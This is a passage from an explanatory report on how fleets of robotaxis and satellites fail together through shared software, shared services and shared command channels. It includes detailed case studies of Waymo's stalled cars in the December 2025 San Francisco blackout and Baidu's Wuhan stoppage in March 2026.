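# How fleets of autonomous vehicles and spacecraft fail together under shared control

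## How a fleet comes to fail together

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in traffic across Wuhan, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads. Police reported no injuries and gave a "system malfunction" as the likely cause, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Baidu had just over 1,000 such cars in the city, so roughly one in ten stopped at about the same time.

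A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself. Companies run robotaxis in fleets of hundreds or thousands of cars, with only a few models and the same software in each car. A constellation is a group of satellites, sometimes several thousand, that one operator builds to a common design and commands from common control centres. Shared design and control make fleets cheap to run and quick to improve, because engineers can make a repair once and send it to every unit. They also mean that one fault can stop or misdirect many units together. When several units fail from one shared cause, engineers call it a common-cause failure, to distinguish it from independent failures that happen to coincide.

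### What runs on board and what runs centrally

Each robotaxi carries its own automated driving system, the hardware and software that drive it without a human under set conditions, such as on certain streets or in certain weather. Sensors feed an on-board computer, which works out what is around the car, plans a path and operates the steering and brakes. The company's central services include dispatch software that matches cars to riders, map servers that distribute changes to the road network, and over-the-air updates that send new software to every car by network. According to Tech Brew, a technology newsletter, robotaxi companies run routing and navigation on a shared central cloud.

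People work at the centre too. In remote assistance, a person answers a vehicle's queries or suggests a path while the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, the person steers. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the largest American robotaxi company's account of its own practice, places its staff in the assistance category. The driving software may request context from a human but "is in control of the vehicle at all times". The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report based on answers from seven American companies, found that nearly all of them describe their operations this way. Tesla is an exception, since its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour. According to the newsletter Changing Lanes, Baidu and its Chinese competitor WeRide also use remote driving.

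These descriptions come mostly from the companies themselves, and all seven refused to tell the senator's office how often their staff step in. The office also pointed to a case from a federal investigation in which a Waymo car acted on wrong information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus, even though the car is free to reject such advice.

The phrase "the AI that controls the fleet" is misleading for most real fleets. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, each car is steered by its own copy of the same driver program, and all the copies use a handful of central services. "Shared controller" here means any software, service or command channel that all members of a fleet depend on, whether it is on board or at the centre. The remedy for a failure depends heavily on that location. A second data centre doesn't fix a defect that every car carries in its own computer, and a flawless driver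 program doesn't help much if every copy stops to wait for the same help desk.

Satellites divide the work similarly. The on-board computer keeps the spacecraft pointed correctly, manages its batteries and temperature, and fires its thrusters. The ground segment (the control centres, antennas and software on Earth) tracks the satellites, plans manoeuvres, and sends commands and new software. A satellite in low orbit is often out of sight of any one antenna, so it must operate on its own between contacts. If its computer detects a serious fault, the spacecraft enters safe mode, a reduced state in which it maintains power, temperature and communication and waits for commands. Operators also watch for conjunctions, predicted close approaches between two objects in orbit. Some operators leave the decision to dodge to people on the ground, while others have moved part of it on board.

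### Four couplings

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen's teaching material from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, splits a shared cause into two parts. The root cause is the basic fault, such as a coding error. The coupling factor is whatever the units have in common that exposes all of them to that fault. The coupling factors they list include shared hardware, procedures and maintenance staff. Four coupling factors matter most for fleets of cars and spacecraft.

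One cause is that every unit runs the same software. In May 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one of its cars drove into a flooded road in San Antonio (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Because the cars run identical software, one car's mistake is evidence about all of them. A human driver's mistake in a flood would not have led to a recall, since it reveals little about the next driver. Waymo recalled its robotaxis again that November, over closed freeway lanes and junctions where police direct traffic by hand, and the remedy was again a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

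The nuclear industry has worried about this coupling for decades because reactors rely on several identical safety channels. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance *BTP 7-19* (2024) warns that a design defect can survive all the usual testing and stay hidden until an unusual event triggers it in every redundant channel. Wyman and Johnson, in *Defense Against Common-Mode Failures in Protection System Design*, observe that hardware failures with a common origin are often spread out over time. Valves from a bad batch, for example, wear out one after another, which gives maintenance crews a warning. Software is worse in this respect because identical programs in identical systems can fail in the same instant.

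Units can also fail together because they all depend on the same service. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent in requests for confirmation faster than its remote staff could answer them. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is ample when requests are spread out, but if all the cars asked at once, each agent would face a queue of more than 40. An overloaded service also causes a cascade, which strict definitions of common-cause failure leave out. Each waiting car lengthens the wait for the next, which affects even units that had no trouble of their own.

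An outside event can also trigger the same response across a whole fleet. In November 2026 a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, several Waymo cars blocked junctions, and the company paused its service in the city. The equivalent in orbit is a solar storm, which swells the upper atmosphere and increases the drag on every satellite in low orbit at the same time. A fleet can fail this way even when each unit is doing what its designers intended, because all of them are doing it together.

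The last is a command channel that reaches every unit. Waymo responded to the San Antonio flood with a software update. The channel for such updates can reach nearly 4,000 cars, so it can also send all of them a defect or an intruder's instruction. Similarly, a constellation's control centre can send a wrong command to all its satellites.

### The same average, a different worst day

Average failure rates don't show whether vehicles fail together. Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 has a 0.001 probability of failing on a given day, independently of the others. In a second fleet of 1,000, cars never fail singly, but on any given day there is a 0.001 probability that all of them fail together. Both fleets average one failed car per day, so a regulator who compared failures per car or per mile over a long enough period would find no difference between them.

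In the independent fleet, no cars fail on about 37 percent of days, and one or two fail on most other days. Over 1,000 days, five or six cars will probably fail on the worst day. A day with ten or more failures would occur about once in 25,000 years. In the coupled fleet, no cars fail on an ordinary day, but 1,000 fail on the worst day. The standard deviation of the daily count is about 1 in the independent fleet and about 32 in the coupled one.

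The coupled fleet also looks better for most of its life. It has a 69 percent chance of getting through its first year without a failure, while the independent fleet will have had around 365 failures. A clean record over a year or two is therefore weak evidence that a fleet has no common causes of failure. This is a problem because operating records are most of what the public sees.

Making the coupled fleet larger doesn't reduce its worst losses either. If both fleets grow to 100,000 cars with the same daily probabilities, the independent fleet's average loss over the worst 0.1 percent of days falls from nearly 0.6 percent of its cars to about 0.14 percent, because chance failures even out in larger numbers. The coupled fleet's average loss over those days stays at 100 percent. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) proves a general version of this for AI agents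 that all run on one underlying model. Because they share the model, their worst-case loss can't fall below a certain level, however large the fleet grows. The paper is about finance and its numbers are illustrative, but the argument requires only a shared component and a shock that hits it.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026) considers a fleet of robots that would service computers in orbit. Suppose that enough robots are working 99.95 percent of the time, counting only independent breakdowns. If there is also a probability q that a common fault disables all of them, the fleet's availability is (1 − q) × 0.9995. When q is one in a thousand, availability is about 0.9985, below a target of 0.999. Adding robots brings the 0.9995 closer to 1, but availability can never exceed 1 − q. The paper concludes that the robots need independent power,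 recovery firmware and passive mechanics, because adding robots cannot meet the target by itself.

### The beta-factor model

Real fleets lie somewhere between the two made-up ones. The beta-factor model describes where. The engineer K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and Rausand and Lundteigen call it perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits a unit's total failure rate into a share, beta (β), from causes that hit all the units together, and an independent remainder, 1 − β. β is therefore the probability that a given failure is a common-cause failure.

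Consider a system with two redundant channels, say two computers either of which can bring a car to a stop. Each fails with probability p = 0.0001 in a given hour. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour with probability p², or 1 in 100 million. With a common share the probability becomes approximately

(1 − β)²p² + βp.

For β = 0.01, the independent term is still about 1 in 100 million, while the common term is 1 in a million. A common-cause share of 1 percent therefore makes the double failure about a hundred times as likely. Adding a third channel would cut the independent term to roughly 1 in a trillion but would not change the common term. Rausand and Lundteigen likewise note that the common-cause part of the formula is the same for voting schemes that need one working channel out of two and those that need two out of three.

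The result then depends heavily on the value of β, for which there is little evidence. The checklist in IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety electronics, gives values between 0.5 and 5 percent for the computing part of a safety system. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that its scores look somewhat arbitrary. An older checklist, from 1987, gives values as high as 30 percent. Both checklists were designed mainly for hardware.

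For identical software the figure should be much higher, and *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much higher. It examines a nuclear reactor's digital shutdown system, in which eight identical processors, two in each of four divisions, decide from sensor readings whether to trip the reactor. Shorthill and colleagues scored the processors on factors such as diversity, testing and similarity of inputs, with weights adjusted for software. They estimated that 4.5 percent of hardware failures and 42.9 percent of software failures would be common to all eight processors. Another 56.8 percent of software failures would be common to the pair within a division, and only about 0.3 percent would affect a single processor. The case study assumed no software diversity, and the numbers rest on expert judgment because hardly any operating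 data exist, so their precision means little. But their rough size is plausible, because two processors running the same program on the same input would probably both hit the same bug.

The table applies a range of values to the two-channel system and to the fleet of 1,000 cars, where each car still fails with probability 0.001 a day.

| Share of failures that are common (β) | Both channels fail in a given hour | Whole fleet fails together, on average |
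|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | practically never |
| 1 percent | about 1 in a million | every 274 years |
| 10 percent | about 1 in 100,000 | every 27 years |
| 43 percent | about 1 in 23,000 | every 6.4 years |
| 100 percent | 1 in 10,000 | every 2.7 years |

With a β of 43 percent, adding a second channel cuts the risk of relying on one by little more than half. Nobody has published a β for a robotaxi fleet, and a figure for eight processors in a reactor doesn't apply to cars.

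The model also simplifies by assuming that a common cause always disables every unit, whereas in Wuhan about nine in ten cars apparently kept going. Shorthill and colleagues suggest that failures can be partial because a software defect does nothing until an input triggers it, and units with different inputs may not receive that trigger together. In their reactor, another set of processors received the same inputs in every division, and its fleet-wide share was 0.568 instead of 0.429. Cars on different streets receive different inputs, which keeps most defects from appearing everywhere at once. A blackout or a storm removes some of that protection because it exposes hundreds of cars to the same unusual conditions in the same hour.

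### Stopping, carrying on and taking over

Designers must decide what a machine does after a fault. A fail-safe design shuts down or stops in a harmless state. A fail-operational design keeps performing its essential function, at least for a stated time. For example, a fail-operational car that loses one steering motor can still steer itself to the roadside. Graceful degradation means losing function in steps as faults mount. Many combustion engines, for example, have a "limp home" mode that lets the car finish its trip at reduced speed.

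In *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) found many papers on automated driving that use these terms without defining them. They propose reserving "fail-operational" for a system that keeps its full performance and using "fail-degraded" for anything less. A looser sense of "fail-operational", which allows reduced performance, is also common. It suits vehicles well enough, since a damaged car only needs to reach a safe place.

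Their vocabulary is less useful than their observation that how one classifies a response to a fault depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Their example is a car with electronic steering and two motors. Motor A develops a fault and shuts down, which is fail-safe behaviour for the motor. If motor B can supply all the force the car needs, the steering is fail-operational. If motor B is weaker, the steering is degraded. If there were no motor B, the same shutdown would leave a moving car unable to steer.

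An automated vehicle that cannot go on driving tries to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, ideally at the side of the road. Stolte and colleagues point out that, on one standard reading, a minimal risk condition is whatever state the vehicle ends up in after its safety mechanisms have run, and the risk may still be too high for that state to count as safe. For example, a car stopped in the fast lane is stable, but its safety depends on the traffic behind it.

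An override is independent if it can take over or stop a system and does not share the main controller's causes of failure. A button that cuts power to the motor through its own wiring would be independent of software faults. If the button instead sends a message through the car's main computer to the company's servers, the fault that stops the car may also disable it. Tech Brew reported that some passengers in Wuhan said their SOS buttons did not work, though nobody has established why. An override can be independent of one fault but not another, so the backups in real fleets have to be investigated case by case.

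### Why a hundred safe stops may be unsafe

When one car meets a situation it can't handle, stopping is usually sensible. Other drivers go round it, a remote agent sorts out the problem, or somebody comes to move it. Each of these depends on stops being rare, because it needs room on the road, a free agent or a nearby recovery crew.

Mass stops exhaust all three. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of an investigation by the magazine *Fast Company*, cites an estimate by Missy Cummings, a professor at George Mason University, that a typical robotaxi delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve. At that rate, a company with ten crews can clear one stopped car in 20 minutes. If 100 cars stop together and each needs a crew, clearing them all takes three hours and 20 minutes, even ignoring the traffic jam that the crews must drive through. A company with only enough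 crews for an average of one failure a day would take much longer.

The stop may also coincide with an emergency, because the event that confuses the cars often requires firefighters as well. During the San Francisco blackout, according to GSMinfo, a stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and another delayed a fire crew on its way to the burning substation by several minutes.

Safety rules for single cars can make a mass stop more likely. Several of the companies that answered Senator Markey's office said their cars often seek a minimal risk condition if they cannot reach a remote operator in time. That is reasonable for one car with a bad connection, but if a city's mobile network goes down, the same rule may stop the whole fleet with every car working as designed. Stolte and colleagues note that automotive engineers regularly assume one fault at a time, and that nobody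 can judge whether a state is safe without considering the neighbouring systems. For a car in a fleet, those systems include several hundred other cars running the same program, but an analysis of one vehicle with one fault will normally assume that the rest of the traffic is still moving.

A satellite that enters safe mode cannot stop and keeps circling the Earth at more than seven kilometres per second. This is manageable when its operator can attend to it while other satellites steer clear. If the whole constellation enters safe mode together, or loses its ground segment, the satellites that would have moved out of the way are drifting too.

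## Waymo's stalled cars in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across nearly a third of the city. Fortune reported that by evening, Waymo cars were stopped at the dark intersections, some in the middle, with their hazard lights blinking while other drivers swerved around them. The company had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

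As far as is known, the cars themselves were working. Waymo said many stopped because they were waiting for answers from its remote staff, who could not keep up with the requests.

### The afternoon and evening

The most detailed timeline is in Waymo (2026), a filing of 30 January to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. Some traffic signals were dark from noon. Waymo says its cars crossed the affected intersections without notable trouble for about five hours. At about 3 p.m. it began calling some cars back to the depot because its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. requests for remote assistance rose far above normal, and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended its service and sped up efforts to park the cars or bring them in. Service resumed on Sunday afternoon, except where the power was still out. On Monday the utility, Pacific Gas and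 Electric, was still reconnecting thousands of customers.

The city's records only partly fit this account. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments, describes a Waymo car blocking the street near the burning substation soon after the first fire crew arrived at 2:20 p.m. Firefighters had to move it to let more units in. Dispatchers began calling Waymo's hotline for first responders at around 3 p.m. Both events happened before 5 p.m., so an overload that started then can't explain them.

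The city's incident reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo suspended service. A suspension stops new rides, but every car still has to get off the street, and some probably had to cross more intersections where the traffic lights were out.

### How a precaution became a backlog

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), published three days after the blackout, explains why the cars stalled. A Waymo car treats a dark signal as a four-way stop and usually proceeds on its own. Sometimes, though, its software sends a request to remote assistance to confirm that it should go, and the car stays put until an agent replies. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, when it had far fewer cars, and says it worked well in smaller outages.

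On 20 December the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, and the requests came in what Waymo calls "a concentrated spike". Replies were slow, and the waiting cars added to congestion on streets where police were already directing traffic.

The cars were coupled both by a shared rule for when to request human help and by the shared pool of people who answered. Either coupling would have been fairly harmless without the other. Cars that could decide alone would not have needed the pool, and if their rules had varied, requests would have peaked less sharply.

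The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, and in the first days several outside experts told Axios that the cars had probably lost contact with their remote operators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, listed three possibilities: lost communications, advice that the cars' software rejected, and a poor system for handling more requests than the staff could answer. Waymo's later statements point to an overload, closest to the third possibility, but nobody outside the company has published a check of this against its logs.

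The January filing also supplied some counts. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blacked-out area. They logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which, under the CPUC's definition, a car could not proceed without outside help. That is almost two stops per car. More than 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest by hand, which means up to about 64 retrievals. (The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently mistaking stops for cars.)

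These counts are hard to interpret because they include stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, and leave out how long each stop lasted. A three-minute stop counts the same as an hour-long one. Waymo at first refused to disclose even the number of stops, claiming at a CPUC conference on 9 January that it was confidential. The Voice of San Francisco reports that a judge reprimanded the company for this.

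### The queue in invented numbers

The figures in this example are invented, because Waymo has not published how many requests arrived per minute or how long agents take to answer one. Suppose ten agents handle San Francisco's requests and each reply takes one minute, so together they can answer ten requests a minute. If four arrive each minute on an ordinary evening, the cars barely wait. Even if demand doubled to eight, few passengers would notice.

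In the blackout, demand rises to 15 a minute. The backlog now grows by the difference, five cars every minute. After ten minutes 50 cars are waiting, and a new request takes five minutes to reach an agent. In general, if λ requests arrive per minute and the staff can answer μ, then for as long as λ exceeds μ the backlog after t minutes is

(λ − μ) × t,

and the wait for a new request is that backlog divided by μ. The system gives little warning before it fails, because a service running at 80 percent of capacity feels much like one running at 40 percent.

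The backlog eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests. Suppose the 15 requests a minute come from 300 cars, each of which needs a confirmation once in every 20 minutes of driving. As more cars stop to wait, fewer requests come in, and the backlog levels off when 100 cars are waiting. The other 200 then send ten requests a minute, which the staff can answer. At that point, a third of the cars are standing in the road, and each waits about ten minutes.

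The order in which agents answer can also matter as much as the number of agents, because stalled cars block each other. Smith noticed in images from that Saturday that some robotaxis were blocking others, and one resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment. If an agent clears the second car in a line before the first, the second still can't move, and it may need another confirmation when its turn comes. If half of all replies were wasted this way, ten agents would do the work of five, the queue would settle at 200 cars instead of 100, and the average wait would rise from ten minutes to 40.

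In the example, either five extra agents or a software change that removed a third of the requests would have prevented the backlog. Acting early also helps, because once 100 cars were waiting, the staff would need about 17 minutes to catch up even if demand returned to its usual four requests a minute.

The few available figures suggest that a shortage of agents may not have been the whole problem. The 7,000 crossings over 11 hours average about 11 a minute. If every crossing had needed a confirmation, each of the roughly 70 agents that Waymo later reported would have received a request every six or seven minutes, which is hardly an overload. If half the crossings fell between 5 and 6 p.m., each agent would have received one about every 72 seconds. That could have overwhelmed them only if replies took longer than that, many agents were busy with other cities, or the system assigned requests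 badly. The calculation is rough because the 7,000 covers only successful crossings, a car may send several requests, and the number of agents on duty that evening isn't public.

### The people on the other end

The known details of the staffing came out in February and March 2026, partly under pressure from Senator Markey. About half of the roughly 70 agents work in Arizona and Michigan and half in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only the Event Response Team, a US-based group that handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a stopped vehicle. The 70 include that team, so fewer people could move a car than could advise one.

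On 2 March 2026 a committee of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, questioned Waymo about the blackout. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood asked how the company could justify relying on operators in the Philippines during a local emergency. Distance probably added little delay. Waymo gives the median one-way delay as 250 milliseconds from abroad and 150 milliseconds within the United States, and both are tiny compared with a wait of several minutes. It is fairer to ask whether someone overseas can judge conditions on a San Francisco street as well as a local, but no published evidence settles this.

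Waymo's representatives also explained why they had not suspended the service sooner. Sam Cooper, who manages the company's incident response programme, said it did not cancel trips at once because its protocol was to get riders to their destinations. The utility's estimates of when power would return had also been too optimistic. Cooper called the delay in communicating with the city "unacceptable". According to SFCTA, the company still declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet size, or when it would add capacity.

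Waymo's hotline for emergency services had failed at the same time. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold; one dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed its answers on the hotline. The overload that had stuck the cars therefore also delayed the city's attempts to report them. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally called Waymo's chief executive and asked him to clear the cars from the roads.

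According to SFMTA, dispatchers had a similar problem during another emergency in June 2025. They called the same hotline five times, spent 38 minutes on those calls without an effective response, and got help only after the mayor sent a text message.

### Firefighters as tow crews

According to the city's filing, a disabled Waymo car delayed the ambulance for 40 minutes on its way to a call that had come in at 5:14 p.m. Staff called the hotline at 5:28 and 5:55 to ask when a field team would arrive. At 5:32 p.m. the fire department sent crews to a burning building near Grant Avenue and asked autonomous vehicle companies to keep their cars out of the area. A Waymo car still blocked one of the units, and 21 minutes after that request a dispatcher was still on hold. Stopped Waymo cars also blocked seven public transit vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

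Firefighters who need to move a stalled car while responding to an emergency first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they contact the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company can't reposition the car remotely, it can release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Mary Ellen Carroll, head of the city's Department of Emergency Management, told the hearing that responders were becoming "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, and Waymo's representatives agreed that responders should stay focused on emergencies.

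The city identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Responders moved cars in at least four of them, while Waymo said it knew of two such cases. The city thinks its figures are too low because its staff were too busy to write reports. It also concedes that it can't cleanly separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent that day, and the large majority were unrelated to robotaxis.

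### Management, staffing or design

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that Waymo's trouble in the blackout was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a software failure in the cars. He said the company could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The city's timeline supports his last point, since dispatchers had been calling for almost three hours before Waymo suspended service.

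Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, argued in a Reuters analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail that remote operators exist for situations the automation can't handle, and that the federal government should require companies to have backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. A backup centre would help if the main one lost its power or network. It would help with a surge in requests only if it added people quickly, and paying dozens of trained agents to stand by for a rare event is expensive. Both Cummings and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

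Smith also suggests that Waymo's approach, including its remote assistance, may treat each car as independent when the cars are parts of a larger system. Clearing a jam may require releasing one particular car before the others, which is difficult if agents see requests one at a time. He questions whether a car that pauses in a live lane should be classed as fully able to look after itself. He has argued for years that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard, so that not every stationary state qualifies.

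Smith's account seems the most useful of the three because it explains how a modest staff shortage could turn into long delays. Koopman separates software from management a little too sharply, because the rule that made cars wait for a confirmation was software, identical in every car. Waymo's first remedy was to change that rule.

Waymo has both apologised and defended itself. Cooper told the hearing that "we did not perform well", according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. In its January filing, however, the company argued that its cars had handled the vast majority of dark signals successfully and that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the CPUC's current rulemaking. The first claim may well be true, but it describes average performance, and the harm to the ambulance and the two fire responses came from so many cars stopping in one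 evening.

### The repair and the July gridlock

Waymo's main fix lets staff mark a region as blacked out. Cars there receive this information and send fewer requests about dead signals. A second change alerts staff when such requests suddenly increase, so that they can step in earlier and a backlog has less time to grow. The company also says it has trained its hotline staff further and now sorts problems by priority. The first two changes are sensible, but the first requires someone or something to recognise the blackout and mark the right area.

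The next mass stoppage, on 4 July 2026, did not directly test any of this. *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* (Small, 2026) reports that more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks, and that Waymo cars blocked junctions as the crowd tried to leave, delaying some people for over three hours. KQED reported that more than 30 of the cars got stuck in the only parking area for the show. Several ran out of charge and needed towing. ALT 98.7's *4th Of July Gridlock Causes Self-Driving Cars To Die* (2026), relaying NBC News, attributes the congestion to heavy traffic and unplanned road closures.

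In the July gridlock, the cars were short of battery charge, a problem the repair for dark traffic signals did not address. Because the signals were not the problem that night, the gridlock provides little evidence about whether that repair works, and no public evidence yet shows how the cars would behave in a second large blackout. An electric robotaxi in a jam keeps powering its computers and sensors, so cars stuck in the same jam drain together while none of them can reach a charger. Once a car's battery is empty, a remote agent's advice cannot move it, and it needs a tow truck that has to get through the same traffic.

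On both evenings, Waymo kept many cars in an area where conditions were getting worse, and the cars then became part of the obstruction. A broader fix would have been to limit how many cars may enter such an area, or to withdraw them early. This would help with a blackout, a fireworks crowd or an earthquake without anyone having to predict which would come next.

### What California's regulators concluded

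Two California agencies oversee robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether the cars are safe enough for public roads, and the CPUC regulates passenger service. Both said in December 2025 that they were looking into the blackout. Neither appears to have published a finding on what caused the stoppages or whether Waymo broke any rule.

The CPUC came closest to assessing Waymo's new procedures. In May 2026, while considering Waymo's application to expand in Northern and Southern California, its staff asked the company how it protects riders during operational disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had protested against the expansion, citing the blackout and warning that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), dated 14 August, approved the expansion. The staff found Waymo's answer responsive to their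 request, and ruled that the protest lay outside their authority because the DMV regulates safe operation on the road. They did not assess whether the new procedures would work.

The DMV had meanwhile updated its autonomous vehicle rules in April to include reporting of immobilised cars and a two-minute limit for leaving an emergency zone, according to the California Legislature. The changes respond to this kind of failure but are not a ruling on the blackout incident.

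San Francisco had asked the CPUC to make disaster planning an early priority, with emergency plans that scale with fleet size and joint exercises to test them. The first proposed decision in the proceeding, Commissioner Matthew Baker's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers permits, exemptions, airports and similar administrative matters and has no section on stoppages. The commission cannot vote on it before 8 October 2026, and the proceeding would stay open afterwards.

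## Baidu's robotaxi stoppage in Wuhan, March 2026

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, Wuhan's traffic police began receiving calls that driverless taxis had stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service. Police, transport officials and company staff responded, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a notice early the next morning, the police said that all passengers had got out safely and that they were still investigating the suspected system malfunction.

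That investigation has produced no public result. Neither Baidu nor the authorities appear to have explained the stoppage, so every account of its cause comes from passengers, outside experts or press reports that name no source.

### The night on the ring roads

Some of the cars stopped on Wuhan's ring roads, which are elevated, carry fast traffic and have no traffic lights, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes cars standing in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing. The doors still opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out between lanes of moving traffic and called the police.

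One of them, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated stretch of the Third Ring Road. His journey should have taken about 20 minutes but took nearly two hours, according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang Zhen, 2026). A Hong Kong report, HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？* (2026), has more detail from a Mr Lu, probably the same man. Lorries were speeding past on both sides, the SOS button did not connect, and calls through the back-seat screen kept dropping. At about 10 p.m. the car drove itself to the shoulder. He stayed inside until the police and an Apollo Go driver arrived at about 11 p.m.

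HK01 also reports that Lu had been stuck for nearly two hours by 10 p.m., which would mean he got stuck almost an hour before the first call to the police. Either the reported timing is imprecise or some cars stopped well before anyone reported them.

A second passenger, a Ms Zhou, said her car kept warning her that it had a problem and that she should not open the door. It drove on for more than ten minutes, then stopped on an elevated road. A passing traffic officer helped her out, but she still had to pay the fare.

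Reports conflict on whether anyone crashed into the stopped cars. Wang Zhen mentions videos of cars hit from behind, and Shuzhi Yanjiushe's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary written 100 days after the event, counts several rear-end collisions. Infobae's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para 'robotaxis' tras incidente en Wuhan* (2026), from the Spanish news agency EFE, reports no accidents. Given the videos, some minor collisions seem likely.

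### How many cars stopped

The usual figure of at least 100 robotaxis comes from a traffic police officer in a video published by The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. It was not an official count. *Wuhan police rescue passengers stranded in robotaxis* (Liu and Chen, 2026) noted the next day that officials had not announced how many vehicles or passengers were involved. TechNode reported dozens of vehicles, and Shuzhi Yanjiushe reported 80 to 100.

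These differences matter less than the uncertainty about fleet size. Caixin Global and The Next Web report more than 1,000 cars in Wuhan. The Los Angeles Times reports more than 1,000 across all of Baidu's cities and only hundreds in Wuhan, and Sing Tao Headline's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts the Wuhan fleet at about 400. A hundred stopped cars would be a tenth of a fleet of 1,000 but a quarter of a fleet of 400.

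Neither share shows how far the fault spread, because the relevant total is the number of cars driving at the time. A car in a depot or at a charger can't block a lane, and one that stopped beside a kerb on a quiet street might never have prompted a call to the police. The fault may therefore have affected much more than one in ten of the working cars, but only Baidu has the logs that would show whether it did.

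### The cause, and who has named it

"System malfunction" rules out very little. It could mean a defect in the cars' own software, a failed server or a broken connection.

Baidu's customer service agents told stranded passengers that the network was to blame, and about half an hour into Lu's wait an automated voice in the car mentioned a "network issue". Baidu did not respond to Reuters after the stoppage, to Bloomberg in April or July, or to a Chinese outlet that sent questions on 26 August. On 2 April an official at Wuhan's transport bureau promised that the authorities would publish their findings, but by late July neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026), a repost of a Consumer Daily article, reported on 5 September that Baidu still had not explained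 the failure or what it had changed.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, is the only named expert to have offered a specific cause. He told Wang Zhen that a communication breakdown between the cars and the company's back-end systems was more likely than a failure of the driving software, because so many cars stopped at once. An unnamed industry source told The Paper that something unexpected had probably triggered a safety self-check. By July, Shuzhi Yanjiushe was stating as fact that losing contact with the cloud platform had triggered the cars' "minimal-risk strategy" of stopping where they were. The commentary cites no source for this and may have combined the earlier guesses.

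Zhu's conclusion is plausible, but the simultaneous stops are weak evidence for it because identical software can also fail at the same moment, and a faulty update or map could reach many cars at once. Baidu suspended its Wuhan service in August 2024 because of a map fault, according to FintecDaily.

The passengers' accounts are better evidence. Lu's car eventually drove to the shoulder, so its sensors and steering must have been working by then. A remote driver may have been steering, which a passenger could not easily have noticed. Passengers could call the police on their own phones, so the city's mobile networks had not failed altogether, and any broken connection was more likely in Baidu's systems or in their link to the cars. Zhou's ride fits a lost connection less well, since her car drove for more than ten minutes while warning of a problem. It may have kept driving to allow time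 for the connection to return, or it may have had a different fault.

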